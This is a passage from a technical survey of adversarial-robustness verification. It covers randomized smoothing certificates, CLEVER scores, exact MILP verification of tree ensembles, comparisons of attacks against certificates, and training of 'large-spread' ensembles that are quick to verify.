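which is above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). No other base classifier with the same p does worse, so the formula needs no assumptions about f. It is also the best possible formula that uses only p, because this worst-case classifier changes its answer just beyond r.

In the three-tree example, f gives the negative class only if x2 is above 0.9 and x1 is outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. With noise of σ = 0.25 around (0.5, 0.5), the first condition holds with probability 5.5% and the second with probability 68.9%. Both hold with probability 3.8%, so p is 0.962 and r is 0.44. The true r* of the smoothed classifier is about 0.53. The certificate gives a smaller radius because it uses only the vote share and ignores where f gives the negative class.

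### How the number of copies limits the radius

For most models, nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class. They then classify a much larger set of new noisy copies, count how many are assigned that class, and compute a lower confidence bound on p. If the bound is above 1/2, they put it into the formula; otherwise, the procedure abstains. They treat all other classes as one, so the two-class formula also works for models with many classes.

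The confidence bound has a permitted error probability α, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001. Even if all n copies get the same class, the bound is only α^(1/n), because a class with that probability would still win every vote with probability α. For σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, this gives the largest radius that each sample size can certify:

| Copies, all given the same class | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
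|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 1.09 |

These limits apply even to a model that assigns every input the same class and therefore has no adversarial examples. Going from 1,000 copies to 100,000 takes a hundred times as much computation and raises the limit by about 50%.

With 100,000 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics card. They certified only 500 ImageNet images. More noise raises the limit without extra copies, but it makes the images harder to classify. With σ = 0.25, their ImageNet classifier had a clean accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy was 12% at radius 3. An ℓ2 distance of 1 is enough to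 change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 of 255 brightness levels.

Readers can easily mistake the limit for a property of the model. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, certified language models that classify network traffic as normal or as one of several kinds of attack. Each copy required running an eight-billion-parameter model, so Li used only 200 copies per input. With α = 0.001, this limits the radius to 1.826 times σ. For one model, the median certified radius was 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 at noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, equal to the limit at each level. At least half of the certified inputs must therefore have had unanimous votes, and the medians are only lower bounds on how far these inputs are robust.

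Li also tried 1,000 copies. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.05 by at most 4.1 percentage points, because that radius is far below the limit for either number of copies.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate has a small chance of being wrong. With α = 0.001, the procedure returns too large a radius for at most one input in a thousand on average, so certified accuracy from smoothing is only an approximate lower bound on adversarial accuracy. Cohen and colleagues found the difference negligible for small α. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) therefore classify smoothing as a high-probability method. They also stress that a certificate from any method can be issued for a wrong prediction.

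The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier. In the three-tree example, the point (0.61, 0.91) is 0.42 from the input, within the certified radius of 0.44. The smoothed classifier assigns this point the positive class, as the certificate guarantees, with 63% of the vote, but the original ensemble assigns it the negative class. A developer who certifies the smoothed classifier and then deploys the original ensemble has no guarantee for the deployed model.

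The smoothed classifier must classify many noisy copies of the input for each prediction. Prediction needs far fewer copies than certification, but too few can leave the vote undecided. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' procedure took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An adversary can make the deployed system abstain often without leaving the certified radius, by choosing a perturbation that brings the vote close to a tie. The majority class stays the same, but a small sample often can't establish it.

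### CLEVER, an estimate without a guarantee

Random sampling can also produce a robustness score that looks like a certificate but doesn't guarantee robustness. The best-known example for neural networks is the CLEVER score, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). CLEVER is m/L, where the margin m is the predicted class's score minus a rival's, and L is the steepest slope of the margin near the input. The true L would give a valid lower bound on r*, as with the certificates for networks that limit how fast their output can change.

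CLEVER estimates L from random points near the input. It computes the slope at each point and keeps the largest slope from each batch of points. It then fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima and uses its upper end as the estimate of L. The score is m/L or the radius of the sampled region, whichever is smaller.

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." He shows that gradient masking, which also misleads attacks, makes CLEVER overestimate the perturbation needed to fool a model. A tree ensemble is an extreme case because its slope is zero at practically every random point. The estimate of L would therefore be zero, and every input would get the highest possible score.

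In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) address gradient masking with the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues used to attack masked networks. This removes one cause of wrong scores, but the score is still an estimate.

Smoothing also relies on random samples, but it uses them to estimate a probability. The samples give a lower confidence bound on that probability for any model. They can't give such a bound on the maximum slope, because the steepest point may be in a region so small that no sample lands in it.

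### Exact noise calculations for stumps

For ensembles of stumps, the vote share can be calculated exactly. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, group the stumps by the feature they test. The noise on each feature is independent, so the groups' contributions to the score are independent too. In the three-tree example with σ = 0.25, Trees 1 and 2 together contribute 2 with probability 0.311 and 0 with probability 0.689. Tree 3 contributes 0.5 with probability 0.945 and −1 with probability 0.055. Multiplying the probabilities gives the distribution of the total:

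| Total score | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.294 |
| 1 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.651 |
| −1 | 0.038 |

The positive totals add up to the same p of 0.962 as before, and the certified radius of 0.44 now holds with certainty. A sampling procedure that classified 962 of 1,000 copies as positive would give a lower confidence bound of about 0.94 and a radius of only 0.39.

The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of features. Horváth and colleagues therefore build the model with leaf values rounded to a grid, typically of 100 values, so that many combinations share the same total. They add one feature at a time and keep a table of the probability of each total. The calculation is exact for the rounded model. On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 5s, it took about 0.0006 seconds per image, and the average certified radius was 33% larger than with 100,000 random copies.

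The same table gives ℓ1 certificates if the noise is uniform between −λ and λ on each feature. The radius is then 2λ(p − 1/2). Horváth and colleagues compared their results with those that Wang and colleagues had reported for stump ensembles without smoothing. These are some of the results for the boosted version of their method:

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Wang and colleagues: clean / certified | Horváth and colleagues: clean / certified |
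|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | ℓ1, 1.0 | 98.5% / 64.2% | 100.0% / 83.9% |
| diabetes | ℓ1, 0.05 | 72.7% / 68.2% | 77.9% / 72.1% |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | ℓ1, 1.0 | 92.3% / 66.5% | 96.6% / 94.1% |
| breast-cancer | ℓ2, 0.7 | 91.2% / 60.6% | 100.0% / 82.5% |
| MNIST 1 vs 5 | ℓ2, 0.8 | 95.6% / 63.4% | 99.2% / 96.3% |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | ℓ2, 0.8 | 86.3% / 23.0% | 96.3% / 89.6% |

The two methods certify different models, so the table doesn't show that one proof is tighter than the other. Wang and colleagues' certificates for small stump ensembles were almost exact, so a better proof could have improved them only slightly. Most of the improvement probably comes from smoothing the ensemble and training it for noisy inputs. With very strong noise, the training even placed thresholds outside the range of the data. A stump with such a threshold gives every unaltered image the same output, so it is useful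 only in the smoothed model.

Horváth and colleagues also certify inputs that mix numerical features, such as age, with categorical ones, such as occupation. They smooth only the numerical features. For the categories, they find the changes that shift the score most and subtract the effect of those changes before calculating the vote share. On the Adult dataset, accuracy averaged over the two classes was 77.5% without perturbations. The certified figure at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 was 73.9% if the adversary could change no categories and 61.7% if it could change one.

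The exact calculation also works for a single deeper tree, but not for arbitrary ensembles of deeper trees, because one tree can test several features and different trees can share features. Horváth and colleagues consider this limitation unimportant in practice, since earlier work found deeper ensembles less robust under these norms. But some users will need deeper trees to capture interactions between features, and they can use sampling instead. Li smoothed XGBoost models for three network datasets, adding noise only to the features an attacker controls, and certified 53%, 67% and 74% of test inputs at radius 0.05.

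### When certificates and attacks measure different things

Smoothing certificates usually apply to the ℓ2 norm, while many attacks use ℓ∞. Li reports both kinds of result for the language models and warns that they aren't directly comparable. On the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, 91.4% of inputs withstood an attack with ε = 0.05, while certified accuracy at radius 0.05 was 67.5%. Because these values differ in both norm and denominator, we can't conclude that adversarial accuracy lies between them.

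The attacker could change 14 features by up to 0.05 each, which allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.05 × √14, or 0.187. A certificate needs at least this radius to cover every perturbation the attacker could make. At this radius, certified accuracy was 55.0%.

The 91.4% covers only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy covers all test inputs. The smoothed model classified about 79% of all test inputs correctly. If it was equally accurate on the inputs in the attack test, it classified about 72% of them correctly both before and after the attack. Adversarial accuracy at ℓ∞ ε = 0.05 is then between roughly 55% and 72%. The upper bound may be loose, because Li generated the perturbations against an XGBoost model and then tried them on the language model.

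At ε = 0.15, the attacker can cover an ℓ2 distance of 0.56, but 200 noisy copies with σ = 0.25 can't certify a radius above 0.46. Certified accuracy against this attacker is therefore zero for any model. Li's comparison instead lists 59.4%, the certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.15.

The same ℓ2 radius covers a smaller ℓ∞ perturbation as the number of features grows. Covering an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image requires an ℓ2 radius of 2.8.

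*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) reports certified accuracy under ℓ2 and attack success rates under both norms. For a single smoothed network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 75% and an ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.35 had a success rate of 33.2%. The paper doesn't state the denominator of that rate. If it is the share of all images on which the attack turned a correct prediction into an error, accuracy under attack was about 42%. If it counts only images that the network first classified correctly, accuracy under attack was about 50%. The nearest certified accuracies at σ = 0.25 are 59% at radius 0.25 and 37% at radius 0.5, so the published figures don't give both a lower and an upper bound at any one perturbation size.

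## Attacks, exact methods and approximate certificates compared for accuracy and time

Researchers can run an attack, an exact method and an approximate certificate on the same tree ensemble and measure how far each bound lies from the true r*. Chen and colleagues did this for boosted trees in 2019, and Zhang and colleagues reused their models in 2020 with a better attack.

### Four methods on nine datasets

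Chen and colleagues trained two boosted ensembles on each of nine datasets, one in the ordinary way and one with a robust method that picks each split for its performance under the worst perturbation. The ensembles ranged in size from 4 trees to 200 trees for each of ten classes. They then measured ℓ∞ distances with four methods: the label-only attack by Cheng and colleagues, the exact MILP, its linear-programming relaxation, and their own certificate, which merges trees in groups. They averaged the results over 500 test inputs, but ran the MILP on only 50 for covtype, Fashion-MNIST, HIGGS and MNIST because it was so slow on those datasets.

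These are some results for the ordinary models. The ijcnn1 benchmark has two classes and 22 features, and the task in webspam is to distinguish spam pages from other web pages using 254 features.

| Dataset | Attack | Exact r* | Certificate | Attack time | MILP time | Certificate time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 2.18 s | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| ijcnn1 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 2.72 s | 4.64 s | 0.101 s |
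| MNIST 2 vs 6 | 0.152 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 12.0 s | 23.0 s | 0.585 s |
| MNIST | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 11.1 s | 367 s | 5.14 s |
| HIGGS | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 3.80 s | 68 min | 1.29 s |
| webspam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 5.83 s | 47.2 s | 0.404 s |

The attack's average was 5% above the exact value on breast-cancer and about 35 times the exact value on webspam. Someone who had only the attack's results would think that fooling the webspam model takes a change of nearly 3% of each feature's range, when less than 0.1% is enough on average.

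The certificate reached between 66% and 100% of the exact average across the nine datasets, while the linear-programming relaxation reached only 13% to 31%. The 100% is for MNIST and is probably too high, because the certificate's average covers 500 images and the exact one only 50. When Zhang and colleagues ran both methods on the same model, the certificate again averaged 0.011 but the exact average was 0.014, a ratio of 79%. On the five datasets where the MILP was fast enough to run on the full sample, the certificate reached 66% to 99%.

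A tighter version of the certificate, which also checks whether leaves in neighbouring groups overlap, raised the ratio on HIGGS from 79% to 82% but increased the time per input from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds. On covtype, the same change raised the ratio from 79% to 86% and added 2.3 seconds.

Which method is fastest depends on the size of the model. The breast-cancer ensemble has only four trees, so its MILP is small and can be solved about 180 times faster than the attack runs. The small size doesn't help the attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels and needs many queries whatever the model's size. On HIGGS, with 300 trees of depth 8, the attack takes 3.8 seconds per input and the MILP takes 68 minutes. The MILP therefore takes 57 hours for 50 inputs and would take nearly 24 days for 500.

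The certificate was faster than the attack on all nine ordinary models. It was also faster than the MILP on all of them, by a factor of between 3.4 and about 3,200. (For ijcnn1, the paper prints a factor of 4.6, but its own times give 46.)

### Comparing an ordinary model with a robust one

A loose bound can still rank models correctly if it is about equally loose on all of them. The attack in this experiment was not. On the robustly trained models, its average was between 1.01 and 3.2 times the exact one, much closer than on the ordinary models. It therefore understated the benefit of robust training on all nine datasets, in some cases by a lot:

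| Dataset | Increase according to the attack | True increase in average r* | Increase according to the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| webspam | 1.8 times | 20 times | 22 times |
| MNIST | 5.2 times | 24 times | 23 times |
| HIGGS | 1.5 times | 3.0 times | 2.9 times |

On webspam, the attack's average rose modestly, from 0.027 to 0.048, while the exact average rose far more proportionally, from 0.00076 to 0.015. The certificate tracked the true increase well because it was too low by a similar proportion on both models.

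However, comparing a robust model with an ordinary one by certified accuracy alone may overstate the benefit of robust training, because certificates can be tighter on robust models. For the task of telling 2s from 6s, the certificate reached 81% of the exact average on the ordinary model and 98% on the robust one, so the certified average was 6.7 times higher on the robust model, while the exact average was 5.5 times higher. Andriushchenko and Hein's tree-by-tree bound was also tighter on robust models.

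Robust training also changed the running times. The MILP took longer on the robust model for webspam and the three image tasks, which have the most features. On Fashion-MNIST, the time per input rose from 19 to 41 minutes. On the other five datasets, which have at most 54 features, the MILP was faster on the robust model. On three datasets, the certificate was no longer faster than the attack after robust training. On MNIST, for example, the certificate took 12.6 seconds on the robust model and the attack took 1.41 seconds.

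### A better attack, and other norms

The leaf-combination attack by Zhang and colleagues is designed for trees, unlike the label-only attack in these comparisons. It came within 25% of the exact average on the ordinary webspam model and was faster than the certificate on all nine ordinary models. On HIGGS, the certificate took 13.2 seconds per input, more than 300 times as long as the attack. The slow, loose attack of 2019 therefore poorly represents what attacks on trees can do now.

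Under ℓ∞, whether the certificate or the better attack gave the bound closer to the true value depended on the model. The certificate was closer on the ordinary MNIST model, where the attack was off by a factor of two, but on covtype it was 25% too low and the attack was closer.

Under ℓ1 and ℓ2, the attack was usually the better of the two. Zhang and colleagues also ran the certificates that Wang and colleagues developed for these norms. The table shows the results for two ordinary models. The ℓ1 averages cover only 50 inputs.

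| Model | Norm | Attack | Exact r* | Certificate | Certificate as a share of r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1 | ℓ∞ | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 87% |
| ijcnn1 | ℓ2 | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.030 | 70% |
| ijcnn1 | ℓ1 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.044 | 73% |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | ℓ∞ | 0.097 | 0.065 | 0.053 | 82% |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | ℓ2 | 0.245 | 0.183 | 0.058 | 32% |
| MNIST 2 vs 6 | ℓ1 | 0.783 | 0.568 | 0.057 | 10% |

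Wang and colleagues had found these certificates almost exact on robustly trained ensembles of 20 trees, but the model for 2s and 6s has 1,000 trees and 784 features. With so many trees and pixels, an adversary who can use the full budget on each group of trees can change far more than a real one could. Robust training helped only partly. On the robust version of this model, the certificate reached 45% of the exact average under ℓ2 and 21% under ℓ1.

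The MILP was much faster under ℓ2 than under ℓ∞. On the ordinary model for 2s and 6s, it took 2.5 seconds per image under ℓ2 and 28.7 seconds under ℓ∞. The certificate took 1.1 seconds under ℓ2, so using it instead of the MILP on this model saves about 1.4 seconds per image but gives a bound that is only a third of the true value.

### What makes an ensemble slow to verify

Gerlach and colleagues studied how the choice of model affects the time exact verification takes. Their six datasets ranged from 178 wine samples to a large collection of card payments for fraud detection, and they limited the larger ones to 10,000 samples. They solved the MILP with SCIP on a single processor core and repeated the experiments seven times.

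Gerlach and colleagues varied the depth of random forests from 3 to 9 and the number of trees from 5 to 125. Verification time rose steeply with both, but only depth clearly affected robustness. On the larger or more complex datasets, deeper forests were vulnerable to smaller perturbations. The number of trees made little difference once there were enough of them, so a much smaller forest of the same depth may be enough to choose a sensible ε. They estimate that using a tenth of the trees would make this choice 10 to more than 1,000 times faster, but leave confirming that the shortcut is reliable to future work.

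They also compared eight training methods, tuning each separately. These included ordinary random forests and ordinary boosted trees. The others included Groot and Robust RF, which build forests with splits that are hard for an adversary to exploit, and Robust Boost, Andriushchenko and Hein's method. Verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset. On any one dataset, verification took about 100 times as long for the slowest method as for the fastest.

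Ordinary boosted trees were among the quickest models to verify, and most forests took about ten times as long. But the models that were quick to verify were often not robust. On the fraud dataset, ordinary boosted trees had a clean accuracy of 76% and an adversarial accuracy of 3%, while Groot forests had 77% and 76%.

It isn't clear that boosting itself makes verification easier. Gerlach and colleagues doubt that the tuned settings alone explain the difference, but they didn't compare boosted trees and forests of equal size. Zhang and colleagues came close to doing so. On seven of their nine datasets, the forest and the boosted ensemble had the same depth and the same number of trees, counting only the trees for the two relevant classes. The MILP was faster on the forest on all seven. On HIGGS, with 300 trees of depth 8, it took 21 seconds on the forest and 52 minutes on the boosted model.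 The forests were less accurate on some datasets, so they may have been simpler models despite their equal size.

Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, again found forests slower to verify, but their forests were deeper than their boosted models. On covtype, the MILP checked 10,000 inputs in 7.7 minutes for a boosted model with 50 trees of depth 6, and in 5.6 hours for a forest with only 25 trees of depth 10. Practitioners usually grow forests deeper than boosted trees, so forests will often be slower to verify in practice. This is probably due more to their depth than to how they combine their trees.

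Size also explains why published times for the same dataset can differ so much. Cascioli and colleagues' MILP took 0.12 seconds per MNIST image on a boosted model with 50 trees of depth 6, which only separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Chen and colleagues needed 367 seconds per image on a model with 200 trees of depth 8 for each digit, where the solver had to compare the correct digit with each of the nine others. The papers also used different computers and solver settings, so their times are only roughly comparable.

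### Verification inside a tuning loop

Verifying a finished model once may be practical even if it takes hours. Tuning takes longer, because a developer who wants a robust model has to train and verify a new candidate for every combination of settings.

Gerlach and colleagues found that verification took 10 to 100 times longer than training for Groot and Robust RF. Suppose a forest takes 1 second to train and 50 seconds to verify. Trying 200 candidates then takes about 3 minutes of training and nearly 3 hours of verification, so a faster training algorithm would hardly shorten the process.

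Other methods take longer to train than to verify. For Robust Boost models, training took about ten times as long. On the fraud dataset, training one took 47 minutes, compared with 2.5 seconds for a Groot forest, and its adversarial accuracy was only two percentage points higher. Treant, which optimises its splits against an explicit attacker, needed 48 minutes to train on the 351 samples of the Ionosphere dataset. The resulting model was up to 1,000 times faster to verify than to train, but a Groot forest that trained in half a second was more robust (92% against 88%). On the three largest datasets, Treant exceeded the 48-hour limit for training, tuning and verification combined.

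Gerlach and colleagues therefore had to reduce the computation needed for verification during tuning. They tried the obvious replacement, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, but the preliminary results were inconsistent, so they ran the exact method on a small subsample of the validation data.

They don't explain the inconsistency, but the earlier comparisons suggest that it arises because the attack overestimates r* much more on some models than on others. Tuning makes this worse because it keeps the candidates with the highest measured robustness, which can include models on which the attack happens to do badly as well as truly robust ones. The more candidates the developer tries, the more likely it is that the attack did badly on the winner. A certificate would also distort the choice, in favour of models that are easy to certify, but the winner would have at least the certified robustness.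 Gerlach and colleagues suggest tuning with the certificate by Chen and colleagues, or dropping weak candidates after checking only a few inputs.

Adversarial training needs more searches than tuning, since it generates new adversarial examples while the model is learning. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) rules out the MILP for this because finding a single example can take up to an hour. It also warns about using a faster attack instead, because when Kantchelian and colleagues trained a model on examples from a fast attack that changes as few features as possible, the model became weaker against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

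### Exact answers for a few inputs or bounds for many

An exact method removes the uncertainty about each input it checks, but a small sample adds uncertainty about all the others. If adversarial accuracy on a large test set is p, and an exact method checks n randomly chosen inputs, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Chen and colleagues certified 78% of test inputs at ε = 0.2 for their robust MNIST model. Their certificate took 12.6 seconds per image and the MILP 615 seconds. With p = 0.78, this gives:

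| Inputs checked | Margin of error | Time with the MILP | Time with the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11.5 points | 8.5 hours | 10.5 minutes |
| 500 | ±3.6 points | 3.6 days | 1.75 hours |
| 5,000 | ±1.1 points | 36 days | 17.5 hours |

These times are for finding a distance, and either method would check a single ε faster. The comparison depends on the ratio between the two methods' times.

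With 50 inputs, an exact result of 78% is compatible with an adversarial accuracy anywhere from about 66% to 90%. The certificate can check 500 inputs in about a fifth of the time. It will miss some robust inputs, so its result is too low on average, and no number of inputs corrects that. But the total error may still be smaller. The expected squared error of an estimate is

bias² + p(1 − p)/n

where the bias is the share of inputs that are robust but not certified. For the exact method with 50 inputs, the bias is zero and the typical error (the square root of this formula) is 5.9 percentage points. For the certificate with 500 inputs, the second term alone gives 1.9 points. The certificate is therefore more accurate overall as long as it fails to certify fewer than about 5.6% of inputs that are in fact robust.

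Whether a certificate meets this condition depends on the model. Andriushchenko and Hein's bound would meet it easily on their robust models, but not on all of their ordinary ones. For an ordinary model, it can be worth running the exact method on a small sample first to see how much the certificate misses.

Another advantage of the certificate is that its bias can only be downward. If it certifies 78% of 500 random inputs, adversarial accuracy on the whole test set is very likely at least 74%, however loose the certificate is. The exact result from 50 inputs supports only a lower limit of about 66%. An attack on the same 500 inputs gives the corresponding upper limit. The leaf-combination attack took 0.3 seconds per input on this model, so it would take less than three minutes for all 500.

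The exact method is still better when the question is about particular inputs, such as a disputed loan decision, or when the gap between an attack and a certificate is much wider than the sampling error.

### Reusing work from one input to the next

Measuring adversarial accuracy means solving thousands of similar problems on the same model, and most tools solve each from scratch. Cascioli and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples for a given ensemble tend to change the same few features. They generated 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two datasets, MNIST and webspam, and fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

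The method starts with a few hundred inputs and counts which features the adversarial examples change. It selects the most frequently changed ones, then uses a statistical test to check whether it has selected enough. On average, it kept 19% of the features. For each remaining input, it fixes the unselected features at their original values and removes every tree branch that becomes unreachable. The search then runs on the smaller ensemble.

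Cascioli and colleagues compare three settings:

- **Full** searches the whole ensemble, as usual.
- **Pruned** searches only the smaller ensemble.
- **Mixed** tries the smaller ensemble first, with a short time limit, and searches the whole ensemble if that finds nothing.

An adversarial example from the smaller ensemble is always valid for the original model. The fixed features have their original values, so the example never reaches the removed branches, and both ensembles give it the same output. But if the pruned search finds nothing, there may still be an adversarial example that changes one of the fixed features. Even with an exact solver, the pruned setting therefore gives only an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, as an attack does. In the experiments, it missed an adversarial example for 6.4% of inputs on average and 11.8% in the worst case.

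The mixed setting keeps the guarantee for adversarial accuracy because it counts an input as robust only after the full search has confirmed it. It therefore gives the same result as the full setting whenever the full search can finish.

Cascioli and colleagues tested the settings on ten datasets, with the MILP and with Veritas, the heuristic search by Devos and colleagues. These are some of the times for 10,000 inputs:

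| Search, model and dataset | Full | Pruned | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILP, boosted trees, MNIST | 20 min | 3.2 min | 3.6 min |
| MILP, boosted trees, HIGGS | 3.7 h | 1.3 h | 2.3 h |
| MILP, random forest, covtype | 5.6 h | 13 min | 51 min |
| Veritas, boosted trees, MNIST | 1.1 min | 28 s | 35 s |
| Veritas, random forest, road safety | 52 min | 1.5 min | 11.5 min |

The paper's summary reports an average speed-up of 7.7 times, which is the average for the pruned setting and comes with no guarantee. The average for the mixed setting, calculated from the same table, is 2.8 times. Both figures are uncertain for the MILP on random forests, because the full search hit the six-hour limit on six of the ten datasets, and the mixed setting also hit it on four of those six.

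The mixed setting would probably help less on a robust model. It saves time only when the smaller ensemble yields an adversarial example, and robust inputs have none, so they all still need a full search. The models in these experiments had almost no robust inputs at the chosen perturbation sizes. For the boosted MNIST model, ε was 0.3, while the average r* was 0.008. With the MILP on boosted trees, at most about 1% of inputs were robust on nine of the ten datasets, judging by how often the mixed setting needed the full search and what that search found. If 78% of inputs were robust and the full search took as long on them as on the others, the mixed setting could be at most 1.3 times faster.

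The guarantee also doesn't cover r*. The mixed setting accepts any adversarial example found within ε on the smaller ensemble, even if changing one of the fixed features would give a closer one. On the boosted MNIST model, the average distance with the MILP was 0.029 in the mixed setting, more than three times the true value of 0.008.

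## Tree models trained to be quick to verify

Exact verification is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general, but developers only need to verify the ensembles they train. Some restricted models, such as stump ensembles under ℓ∞, are easy to verify. In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues proposed verifiable learning, in which the training algorithm produces only models that a fast exact verifier can handle. Their trees can have any depth, but training restricts where different trees can place their thresholds.

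### Keeping the thresholds of different trees apart

An ensemble is large-spread for a perturbation size ε if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within a single tree can be any distance apart.

The adversary can move feature j anywhere from x_j − ε to x_j + ε, a range 2ε wide. Two thresholds more than 2ε apart can't both lie in that range. For any given input, therefore, at most one tree has thresholds on feature j that the adversary can cross. This allows the verifier to check the trees separately:

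1. Assign each feature to the one tree, if any, whose thresholds on it are within reach.
2. Find the worst reachable leaf of each tree. Getting there only requires changes to features assigned to that tree.
3. Combine these changes into one altered input. They can't conflict, because no two trees need the same feature, and a change made for one tree doesn't cross a threshold in any other.

Under ℓ∞, the size of the combined perturbation is its largest change to any feature, which is at most ε. A single allowed input therefore takes every tree to its worst leaf, so the tree-by-tree bound, normally only approximate, is exact.

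In the three-tree example, the thresholds on x1 in Trees 1 and 2 are only 0.2 apart. At ε = 0.2 they would have to be more than 0.4 apart, which is why checking the trees separately gave a bound of −1.5 instead of the true 0.5.

Suppose we move Tree 2's threshold from 0.4 to 0.1. The ensemble is now large-spread for ε = 0.2. From the input (0.5, 0.5), the adversary can still change Tree 1's output but can't reach Tree 2's threshold, so the bound is −1 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the verifier certifies the input. However, the move also changes the model. The score of the point (0.2, 0.95) goes from −1 to 1, so its class changes.

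### Counting votes

The 2023 verifier handles ensembles in which an odd number of trees, m, each cast one vote. For each tree, it finds the smallest perturbation that makes that tree vote for the wrong class. The adversary needs (m + 1)/2 wrong votes, and since all votes count equally, the best strategy is to fool the trees that require the smallest perturbations.

For example, suppose the perturbations needed to fool five trees individually are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.07 and 0.09, each to a different feature. The adversary has to fool three of the trees. The smallest perturbation that does so has size 0.03 under ℓ∞, about 0.037 under ℓ2 and 0.06 under ℓ1. At ε = 0.05, the input is therefore vulnerable under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but robust under ℓ1.

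Calzavara and colleagues proved that this check is exact under every ℓp norm they consider. It takes O(N + m log m) time, where N is the total number of nodes and the m log m term comes from sorting the trees by perturbation size.

### Boosted ensembles

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to boosted ensembles. Under ℓ∞, the verifier only has to add up the value of each tree's worst reachable leaf, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

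Under other norms, verification becomes the same kind of knapsack problem as for stumps under ℓ1 and ℓ2, because boosted trees differ both in how hard they are to fool and in how much they change the score. Calzavara and colleagues proved that verification under these norms is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles.

Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. Each number becomes a stump on its own feature. Crossing the stump's threshold takes a perturbation slightly smaller than the number and raises the score by exactly that number. The target is both the limit on the perturbation's ℓ1 norm and the score that the adversary must reach. If the list is 3, 5 and 6 and the target is 8, the adversary can cross the thresholds for 3 and 5. If the target is 7, every combination within the limit gives too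 low a score, so the input is robust. Since each stump has its own feature, the ensemble is large-spread for any ε.

Calzavara and colleagues also give a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for these norms. Its running time is polynomial in the numerical value of the budget, but can be exponential in the number of digits needed to write it down. The algorithm fills in a table in which M(i, q) is the largest change in score towards the wrong class that the adversary can get from the first i trees with budget q:

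M(i, q) = the larger of M(i − 1, q) and the best value of M(i − 1, q − c) + g over the leaves of tree i

Here c is the amount of the budget needed to reach a leaf, and g is the resulting change in score. The verifier certifies the input if the prediction stays correct even under the largest score change possible within the full budget.

Under ℓ0, the budget is the number of features the adversary may change, so the table is small. Under ℓ1, the algorithm first multiplies all distances by a power of ten to get whole numbers. A budget of 0.15 takes 150 steps with three decimals and 150,000 with six. The verifier can use fewer decimals and remain sound by rounding in the adversary's favour, as Wang and colleagues' method for stumps does.

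### Training large-spread ensembles

Ordinary training doesn't keep thresholds far enough apart. In the random forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, any two trees violated the condition, apparently because they reused the same thresholds on a few important features. So selecting compatible trees from a larger forest was not enough.

Their algorithm trains two to six times as many trees as it needs and starts with one of them. It then repeatedly adds the tree whose thresholds conflict on the fewest features. If two thresholds are too close, it pushes them apart by a random amount. If conflicts remain after a fixed number of rounds, it discards the new tree. It can also divide the features into groups and train a separate part of the ensemble on each group, because trees that share no features can't conflict.

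For boosted ensembles, Calzavara and colleagues modified the gradient-boosting library LightGBM so that each new tree avoids thresholds too close to those in earlier trees. This works better with the training process, because each tree is trained to correct the remaining errors using the thresholds that are still available. The algorithm may run out of useful thresholds and stop early.

The condition becomes more restrictive as ε grows. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can use it at ε = 0.015, and at most two at ε = 0.3. Training was also slower at larger ε. With 101 trees, the 2023 algorithm took at most 35 seconds at the smallest ε tested on each dataset, but up to 1,835 seconds at the largest.

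### How much faster verification becomes

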